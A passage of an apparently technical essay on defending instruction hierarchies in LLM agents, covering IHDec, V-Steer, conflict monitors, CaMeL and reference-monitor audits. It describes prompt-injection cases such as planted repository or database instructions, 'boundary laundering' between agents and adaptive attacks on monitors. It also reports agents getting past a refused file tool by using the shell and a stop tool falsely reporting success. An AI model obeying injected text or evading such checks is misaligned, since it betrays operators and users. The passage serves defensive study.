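The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ, so it is zero if removing the text does not change the distribution. Liu and colleagues use the term "role-influence inversion" for cases where a lower-ranking role has more influence than a higher-ranking one. Unlike priority inversion in scheduling, this does not involve one task waiting for another.

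When a lower role *L* has more influence than a higher role *H*, IHDec calculates for each possible token

Δ = log [*P*(token | input without *L*) / *P*(token | input without *H*)].

Suppose the system message asks for capitals and the user asks for lower case. Capitals are likely without the user's message and unlikely without the system message, so Δ is positive for capitals. IHDec scales the Δ values and adds them to the logits. The effect fades as the answer gets longer.

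On conflicts in multi-turn conversations, IHDec raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 31.2% to 50.7%. A Llama model trained with level markers on its tokens reached only 12.6%. IHDec also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 25.8% to 41.9%, but the same model with VerIH training reached 51.7%, so the claim in the IHDec paper's abstract that the method outperforms training-based methods does not hold for Qwen. Zheng and colleagues measured 84.5% for their trained model on multi-turn conflicts, which shows how much these scores depend on the test set-up.

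The weakness of this approach is that influence does not reliably show whether an instruction has been violated. In the coding example, the engineer's request should determine most of what the agent writes, and the operator's rule about flaws should rarely affect it. IHDec could mistake this appropriate difference in influence for an inversion and weaken the engineer's request. This may be why Qwen3-8B's accuracy on compatible instructions fell from 85.2% to 80.4%, although Llama's rose from 66.0% to 71.0%.

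IHDec roughly doubles the time a model takes to answer. It also needs access to the logits and the ability to mask parts of the input, so an operator who rents a closed model cannot use it.

### Steering a model's internal activations

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, change the model's internal activations instead of its final scores. Their method, V-Steer, acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that gather information from earlier tokens. The output of a head is

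*o* = Σₜ *a*ₜ*v*ₜ,

where *v*ₜ is a value vector computed from token *t*, and *a*ₜ is the weight that the head gives to that token. The software normally stores the value vectors of the whole prompt so that it does not have to compute them again for each new token. V-Steer edits the stored vectors once, before the answer begins:

1. The model processes the prompt, which contains a higher-ranking instruction and a conflicting lower-ranking one.
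2. V-Steer finds the heads in which the lower-ranking instruction contributes more to the predicted first token.
3. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of the higher-ranking instruction by 3.5 and those of the lower-ranking one by 0.25.
4. The model writes its answer using the edited vectors.

In tests from *Control Illusion* where the system and user gave conflicting writing instructions, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system's constraint less than 18% of the time without steering and 70–92% of the time with it. Steering slowed generation by only about 1%. When "You must always follow this constraint" was added to the system message instead, models followed the constraint at most 32% of the time, and almost the same attention heads still favoured the user's instruction.

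V-Steer strengthens whichever passage the developer selects, but does not determine which passages conflict or which one should take priority. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues strengthened the constraint attributed to a lower-status source, such as an intern, and weakened the one attributed to a chief executive. With simple prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama then followed the chief executive's constraint 15.9% of the time, down from 42.5%.

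A simpler version strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, which avoids having to locate the conflict. But the user message also contains the task, and with the standard settings this version cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%. Weakening the user message less reduced the loss to 1.9 points and still raised obedience in one set of conflicts from 6.8% to 60.6%.

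Either version would be harder to use in an agent, because each new tool result can bring another conflict. In the coding example, V-Steer would have to weaken the guide's request to publish flaws without weakening its instructions on commits.

### Monitors for the input and the answer

Kariyappa and Suh found that Gemma could recognise conflicts it failed to act on, so they built two monitors. Each one prompts the same model with a separate question.

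The input monitor runs while the model generates its answer and checks whether the latest message conflicts with an earlier, higher-ranking instruction. If it finds a conflict, the software discards the unfinished answer, adds a warning that describes the conflict, and has the model start again. The output monitor checks the complete draft for violations and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

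On requests without a conflict, Gemma's median response time was 46.8 seconds with no monitor. The input monitor raised it by 17%, to 54.8 seconds, and the output monitor raised it by 48%, to 69.4 seconds. Responses take even longer when a monitor detects a conflict, because the model has to answer again or revise its draft.

The output monitor was the more effective of the two on rule-following conflicts in long conversations. It reduced failures by 81–99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. A fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy also helped considerably, but a warning about the specific conflict worked better.

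Monitoring worked less well against an attacker that could adapt. For GPT-5.3, the best monitor reduced failures by 86% when the conflicting messages were fixed in advance, but by only 45% when another model kept revising its attacks. The attacking model had up to eight tries at each of 160 tasks and learned after each try whether it had succeeded. The two figures come from different benchmarks, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

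When these attacks succeeded, the input monitor had almost always detected them, so the model usually broke the rule despite receiving a warning. The output monitor missed most of the successful attacks because it approved the drafts. In the tests with fixed attacks, it often approved refusals from Claude that quoted the phrase Claude was supposed to protect.

Claude's input monitor gave a needless warning on 12.2% of compatible rule-following requests, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.3. At Claude's rate, an agent that checks every new message could lose a lot of time to false alarms.

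Kariyappa and Suh also tried the monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the tool results an agent reads. Both monitors reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 3.69% to zero without reducing the amount of useful work it completed. GPT-5.3 and Claude resisted nearly all of these attacks without a monitor, so the test shows little about how much the monitors help those models.

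For an agent, the draft may be a tool call. If the scaffold posts the security flaw before the input monitor finishes, discarding the draft will not make the flaw private again. The scaffold therefore has to wait for the check to finish before making any call it cannot undo, which loses some of the time saved by running the monitor in parallel.

### What a stronger system prompt changes

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still rewrite its system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same user requests under system prompts with eight different aims, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or following higher-level instructions. They tested each kind of prompt at three levels of clarity.

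A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless ones, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that the model's refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

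Clearer prompts mainly changed *c*, which fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with explicit prompts that also gave a default for uncertain cases. The change in *d*′, from 2.36 to 2.41, was not statistically significant. A model with these average values would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones with the vague prompts, and about 80% and 5.8% with the explicit ones.

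The aim of the prompt affected both measures, but it affected *c* much more. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering.

The study included recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but tested the three proprietary models on only 28–30 requests each. It also measured how models handle harmful requests, which is a different task from resolving conflicts between instructions. Prompting can improve conflict resolution. The hint used with VerIH raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on conflicts from 71.1% to 91.0%, while its score on compatible instructions stayed at about 94%. If the hint had only made the model more reluctant to follow users, the score on compatible instructions would probably have fallen.

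An operator who strengthens a rule should therefore test it with requests the agent should follow and requests it should refuse. For the coding agent, one test could ask it to follow the guide's commit format and another could try to get it to publish a flaw. If the new wording makes the agent reject both, it has become more cautious but no better at ranking instructions.

### Which failures each method can repair

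Kariyappa and Suh sorted the failures that remained under their monitors by stage (identification, conflict resolution or realisation). Nobody has done the same for most of the other methods, so the table relies largely on how each method works.

| Method | Stage it can repair | How the coding agent could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 training | Mainly conflict resolution | It ignores everything in the contributor guide, including the commit format |
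| IH-Challenge | Potentially all three, since the reward depends on the final answer | It obeys the rule in one message and breaks it through a later action |
| VerIH | Identification and conflict resolution, with some pressure on realisation | It reasons correctly, then describes the flaw in a public commit |
| Gravity-weighted training | Mainly conflict resolution | It confuses two neighbouring levels, such as the operator's rules and a user's saved settings |
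| IHDec | Realisation, and earlier stages if the rule had too little influence | It neglects the engineer's request because that request had the most influence |
| V-Steer | Realisation, once someone has identified and resolved the conflict | It publishes the flaw because nobody marked the guide's request as conflicting |
| Input monitor | Identification and conflict resolution | It receives the warning and publishes the flaw anyway |
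| Output monitor | All three, if it recognises the violation | The monitor approves a commit message that reveals the flaw |
| Clearer system prompt | Identification and conflict resolution, in some models | It refuses harmless work as well |

Realisation, the stage where the model acts on its reasoning, is the hardest to secure. As the monitors removed other failures, cases where the model reasoned correctly but still broke the rule made up a larger share of those left. Reinforcement learning trains this stage because it rewards only compliant answers. But IH-Challenge and VerIH reward single written answers, while an agent may take hundreds of actions, any of which could break the rule.

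Even rare failures add up over a long job. If a model handled each conflict correctly 99% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would have a 63% chance of at least one override in 100 conflicts. An attacker who can keep trying would raise that chance. To rule out a public post, the operator needs a control outside the model, such as denying the agent write access to the issue tracker.

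## Which scheduling remedies carry over to agents

A scheduler's remedies work regardless of what its tasks contain, because ordinary code applies them. An agent's scaffold is also ordinary code, and it can control which model call goes next, whether a tool call runs and when a subagent has to stop. Remedies that change only when work runs therefore have workable counterparts in an agent, but those that would also change what the work is allowed to do need more care.

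### Lending urgency to a subagent

Under priority inheritance, a task holding a lock runs at the priority of the highest-priority task it blocks. A scaffold could handle urgency the same way. If the operator sends a correction to a file that a subagent has locked, the scaffold would mark the subagent's model calls as urgent until the subagent releases the file.

In the example of a subagent with ten six-second model calls left, queueing behind other agents stretched a one-minute wait to ten minutes. Suppose the subagent's calls go to the front of the queue instead, and the other agents' calls also take six seconds. Each call then waits at most six seconds for a free slot, so the correction waits at most 10 × (6 + 6) = 120 seconds. The subagent's work and permissions stay the same.

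For this to work, the scaffold has to record which agent holds the file and which agents are waiting for it, and few scaffolds do. The scaffold also has to control the queue for model calls. If the queue is inside the provider's server, the provider has to accept a priority with each call.

Yodaiken's objection about locks without a single owner also applies here. If five agents hold the five slots on an account, the scaffold can't predict which call will finish first, so it can't choose which one to speed up. Urgency also doesn't help a subagent that is waiting for a slow website or for a person to approve a command.

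Priority inheritance is the wrong remedy when the higher-priority instruction is an order to stop. A scheduler lets the low-priority task finish because stopping it partway would leave shared data half changed. Finishing the login rewrite faster doesn't help an operator who wants it stopped, so the operator needs a way to interrupt it.

### Limiting how long an order can wait

Yodaiken suggested that a server should break long jobs into parts and check for new requests between them. Suppose an agent's job has 20 steps of 30 seconds each. If the scaffold delivers messages only when the job ends, an order to stop can wait up to 600 seconds. If it delivers them between steps, the order waits at most 30 seconds. For an order that arrives at a random moment, the average wait falls from 300 seconds to 15.

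The 30-second limit fails if one step starts a subagent that runs for an hour, so subagents have to check for messages too. Zeph (2026), an open-source agent, can link a foreground subagent's cancellation signal to its parent's, so that cancelling the parent also cancels the subagent. The limit also covers only the delivery of messages, and a model can keep working after it reads an order to stop, so the scaffold should carry out such an order itself.

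Stopping between steps can leave work half done. If the agent is renaming a function in 12 files and stops after the seventh, the program no longer runs. The scaffold could treat the 12 edits as one critical section and either finish or undo them all before stopping. Version control makes file edits easy to undo, but a sent email can't be undone. Li and colleagues, who compared agents with operating systems, found that the agents they surveyed have no way to make a series of steps all-or-nothing, and they rank this among the most urgent gaps they found.

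A lock lease is a lock that expires. It would have helped Cursor's agents, which sometimes never released a lock. A five-minute lease limits a critical section to five minutes, whereas the scheduling protocols set no limit. The lease keeps running while other work delays the holder, so it also limits indirect inversion.

However, the old holder may still be working when its lease expires. If its model call returns after that, it may overwrite the next holder's changes. The scaffold therefore has to reject writes made under an expired lease or, as Cursor later did, any write based on an out-of-date read.

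Permissions also need to expire. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which studies how agents pass permissions to one another, describes a worker that still holds a valid access token after the user cancels its task. Revoking a worker's permissions is a separate step from ending its process. Zeph gives subagents permissions that expire, and when it discards its record of a subagent, it cancels the task and revokes any remaining permissions.

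A watchdog is a separate program that acts when something fails to happen on time, as bc_sched did on Mars Pathfinder. A watchdog for the coding agent could track whether the password scan has run and whether the subagent has stopped. It should check the operating system for the subagent's process, because in tests Claude Code's stop tool reported success while the process kept running.

The watchdog also needs its own clock. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, but a false date in a note had no effect in any of 30 runs. When a deadline passes, pausing the agent and removing its write access is usually safer than restarting it. Each time Pathfinder reset, it lost the rest of that day's planned activities.

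Software can also catch a missing safety check before the work begins, if the agent writes its plan as a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates such plans into input for a model checker, a program that examines every path through a system. One of its rules requires a security-monitoring agent that opens an incident ticket to eventually resolve or escalate it.

The researchers wrote seven rules and, for each, one unsafe plan that broke it. Their checker caught all seven plans, while a simpler checker that looked at each tool call separately caught one. They chose rules that the simpler checker could not express, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary plans. The test does show that a program can enforce "scan before finishing" without relying on the model's memory. But a rule that the scan must "eventually" happen sets no deadline, so a plan that leaves the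 scan until last would pass. The job could then run out of time before the scan, so the operator would also need a watchdog.

Another remedy is to avoid sharing. Zeph can give each subagent its own working copy of the project, so subagents editing files don't wait for one another. Their edits may still conflict when someone merges the copies, but that delays only the merge. Separate copies don't help with things that exist only once, such as a production database or an account's limit on model calls.

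### Why a subagent should not inherit authority

Priority inheritance gives a task no new permissions, but lending an agent authority would. Suppose the operator's order is waiting for a subagent that has just read the contributor guide. If the scaffold lent the subagent the operator's authority until it finished, everything that influenced the subagent would gain that authority, including the guide's request to publish security flaws. Anyone who could edit the guide could then use the operator's authority whenever the operator had to wait, which is privilege escalation, or gaining access that nobody meant to grant.

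*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the operating system let it write to any file there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

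The operating system had confirmed that the compiler could write to SYSX. But the compiler had authority both from its own licence to write in SYSX and from the permissions of the user who ran it, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it served two masters and could not separate the authority it had from each.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and permit its use. Instead of typing a file name, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file.

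An agent can become a confused deputy by reading an email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the job is read-only, and the subagent makes the payment with valid credentials. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

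Tymshare's programmers could at least have marked which authority each of the compiler's two writes used, but a model reads every source in one context and doesn't reliably track which source led to an action.

Permissions should therefore shrink as agents delegate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the permissions that every party in its delegation chain has. Zeph similarly sets a subagent's trust level to the lower of the subagent's own level and a cap from its parent, and can restrict the subagent to tools on both its own list and its parent's. Passing down the lowest trust level is the opposite of priority inheritance, which passes the highest priority down a chain of waiting tasks.

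The code doesn't pass these limits on automatically. According to a comment, a subagent that starts another must copy the cap across, and leaving the field empty gives the new subagent no cap. A single omission by a programmer can therefore cause the escalation the cap is meant to prevent.

### The lowest authority among the sources

Limits set at the start do not account for what an agent reads later. Biba's low-water-mark rule, published in 1977 for protecting military data from tampering, does. It gives every program and file an integrity level, which is higher the more important it is that nobody corrupts it. Whenever a program reads a file, the program's level becomes

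min(program's level, file's level).

The program can then change only files at or below its new level, and start only programs at or below that level.

These rules stop low-level data from reaching a high-level file through a chain of intermediaries. A program that reads a file ends up at or below the file's level, and any file it then changes is at or below the program's level, so the level never rises along the chain.

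For an agent, the equivalent is to give each action the lowest authority among the sources that influenced it. If the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page both influenced a tool call, the call has only the web page's authority.

The rule's main weakness is that an agent's level never recovers. A coding agent that reads one untrusted file in its first minute would have the lowest authority for the rest of the session. Compaction would not raise its level, because the summary comes from a context that included the file. Sending a subagent to read the file would only postpone the problem, since the parent's level would fall when it read the subagent's report. The agent would have to start again without the file's text to regain its authority.

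### A required authority for each tool

The priority ceiling protocol relies on values that a designer fixes before the system runs. An operator could similarly fix the authority that each tool requires. Let the operator's authority be 3, the user's 2 and repository text's 0, and let the publishing tool require 3. In the coding example, the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contributor guide all shape the attempt to publish the flaw. The call's authority is

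min(3, 2, 0) = 0,

which is less than 3, so the scaffold refuses it. It would also refuse a call shaped only by the operator and the user, whose authority is 2.

The refusal depends on the scaffold's record of the sources, not on the model. It holds even if the model mistakes the guide for an order from the operator, or if compaction has deleted the rule about reporting flaws.

In *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, a designer calculates ceilings from a list of tasks, whereas a tool's required authority is a minimum that the operator chooses based on the harm the tool could do. A task that fails the ceiling test gets its lock later, but waiting doesn't help a tool call that fails the authority test. Both methods have the advantage of preventing the bad state instead of repairing it.

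The tool rule also refuses a lot of useful work:

| Call | Sources | Authority | Tool requires | Does the scaffold allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the flaw | Operator, user, repository | 0 | 3 | No |
| Publish release notes that the operator ordered, based on commit messages | Operator, repository | 0 | 3 | No, although the operator asked for them |
| Email the flaw to the internal address | Operator, user, repository | 0 | 2 | No, although the operator's rule requires it |
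| Commit the new login code in the guide's format | Operator, user, repository | 0 | 2 | No, although the user wants it |
| Read another file | Operator, user, repository | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Lowering the email tool's requirement to 0 would let the internal report through, but it would also let an attacker use a malicious file to make the agent email anything to anyone. A single requirement for the whole call is too coarse. In the internal report, the operator's rule determines whether to send it and to which address, and only the description of the flaw comes from the repository. A better policy would require authority 3 for the decision and the address, but allow the description to come from any source.

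The scaffold can apply that policy only if it can verify that repository text did not influence the decision. It cannot verify this if one model has processed everything in the same context.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, solves this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that carries out the request.
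2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls in variables, which the privileged model doesn't see.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, it calls a second, quarantined model. This model reads the text and returns a value, but it has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these records and allows or denies the call. One policy requires that a new password come from the user.

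Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. A hostile message in the channel could supply a false address, but it could not add a step to the plan. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block both the false address and Bob's real one, because both come from the channel.

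In the coding example, the contributor guide stays in a variable, so its request to publish flaws never reaches the planner. The agent can still use the guide's commit format if the plan asks the quarantined model for a commit message in that format. But the agent won't follow an instruction in the guide to run a formatting tool first unless the plan already includes that step. OpenAI wants agents to follow harmless instructions in project files, and CaMeL limits this in exchange for a stronger guarantee.

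The most recent tests are in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which extended AgentDojo to systems in which a main agent delegates to specialised ones. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 on each combination of model and defence.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
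| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Two older models account for nearly all of the average improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the target might succeed. CaMeL's advantage for such models is that its protection doesn't depend on how an attacker words the text.

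On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL's protection to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending the protection across agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the lost tasks failed because the program was complete before the agent had seen any data. A CaMeL agent can only take paths that its program already contains, so it cannot add a step after an unexpected result, as an ordinary agent can.

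Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies, so step 5 did nothing in their experiments. Adding policies makes more tasks fail. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49. In 17 of the 97, both CaMeL and their own checker blocked the plan.

Other figures for CaMeL's task completion vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites CaMeL's original result of 77% of tasks solved. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, adapted CaMeL's published code to AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The security results vary much less than the utility results, which depend on the model, the policies and how much the planner can learn from the tool descriptions about what to expect.

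*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) shows that an agent can get similar protection without separating the planner from the data. A programming language's type system tracks what each piece of code may do, and the agent completes about as many tasks as CaMeL.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents delegate. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the information to an outside address. The database agent and the main agent both treated the instruction as data. The main agent's program then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore read the planted instruction and added the email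 to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. Every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent worked this way. The low-water-mark rule would have prevented this by stopping a program from starting another at a higher level. The team's extension prevents it by sending instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

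Two gaps remain in the extended version. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. The interpreter also fails to track some indirect influence. For example, if a program changes a variable only when an email contains a certain word, the variable can keep its trusted label when the word is absent, even though its unchanged value reveals that absence.

### The reference-monitor audit

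CaMeL's checks run in code outside the model. Security engineers have long tested such checks against the concept of a reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) set out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force.

In October 2026 Li and colleagues applied the three criteria for a reference monitor to defences for agents. The table gives some of their verdicts.

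| Defence | Checks every access | Resists alteration | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training on an instruction hierarchy | Partly | No | No |
| Code that intercepts tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tracking of data or separate models, as in CaMeL | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

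Elsewhere, Li and colleagues write that all defences in the model's input, including the instruction hierarchy, fail all three criteria. The "partly" in their table is fairer to training, which makes models resist most conflicts. Training still fails the second criterion, because the attacker's text enters the same computation as the rule and can change the outcome.

The audit judges designs and does not measure how often attacks succeed. A "yes" also applies only to the routes that a check covers. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but the agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs with a real model, four times after the file tool had refused. Boundary laundering is a similar gap in CaMeL, which checked each agent's tool calls but not the messages between agents.

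Some products use a second model to approve actions. Li and colleagues tested two of these monitors with failed replies, such as empty messages and dropped connections. The monitors blocked the action in all ten combinations, which is the safe response. But both read text the agent writes, and one stores its verdict in a file the agent can change. The team did not try to trick either monitor into approving something harmful.

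In the coding example, the operator's most reliable control is a sandbox with no credentials for the public issue tracker. The agent then can't post there through the publishing tool, the shell or a subagent.

### When permission depends on meaning

Suppose the operator wants the agent to report ordinary bugs on the public tracker and keep only security flaws internal. One post is about a misplaced login button, and another explains how to log in without a password. Both posts use the same tool, go to the same destination, and draw on text from the repository. A program that checks only permissions and sources has to allow both or refuse both.

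*DelegateGuard* proves more generally that if a monitor ignores what a message contains and how much, it cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can read. Better labels don't solve the problem, because the two posts can be told apart only by their meaning.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reports a harmless case of the same kind. A user asked an agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, including the planted recommendation. The benchmark counted the attack as a success, but the system had worked as designed, because its policy allowed hotel reviews to reach the user.

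*DelegateGuard* recommends adding content checks and explicit decisions about what to release. A language model or a person could read each public post before it goes out. A model will sometimes be wrong, but if the scaffold lets it refuse posts and not grant permissions, its mistakes can do no more harm than the agent's existing permissions allow. Because of the program, only posts on one tracker need to be checked for meaning, and these are much easier to supervise than everything the agent does.

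This reply works for actions that pass through a tool, but less well for instructions about how the agent should write, such as the operator's rule to include a warning with every command that deletes data. A program can look for the word "warning" but can't reliably tell whether the text warns of the right danger, so the operator still depends on the model's training.

The operator can prevent the leak completely by removing the coding agent's access to the public tracker, but this also stops the agent from publicly reporting ordinary bugs. If the agent keeps its access, a model or a person has to recognise a security flaw in every draft that describes one.
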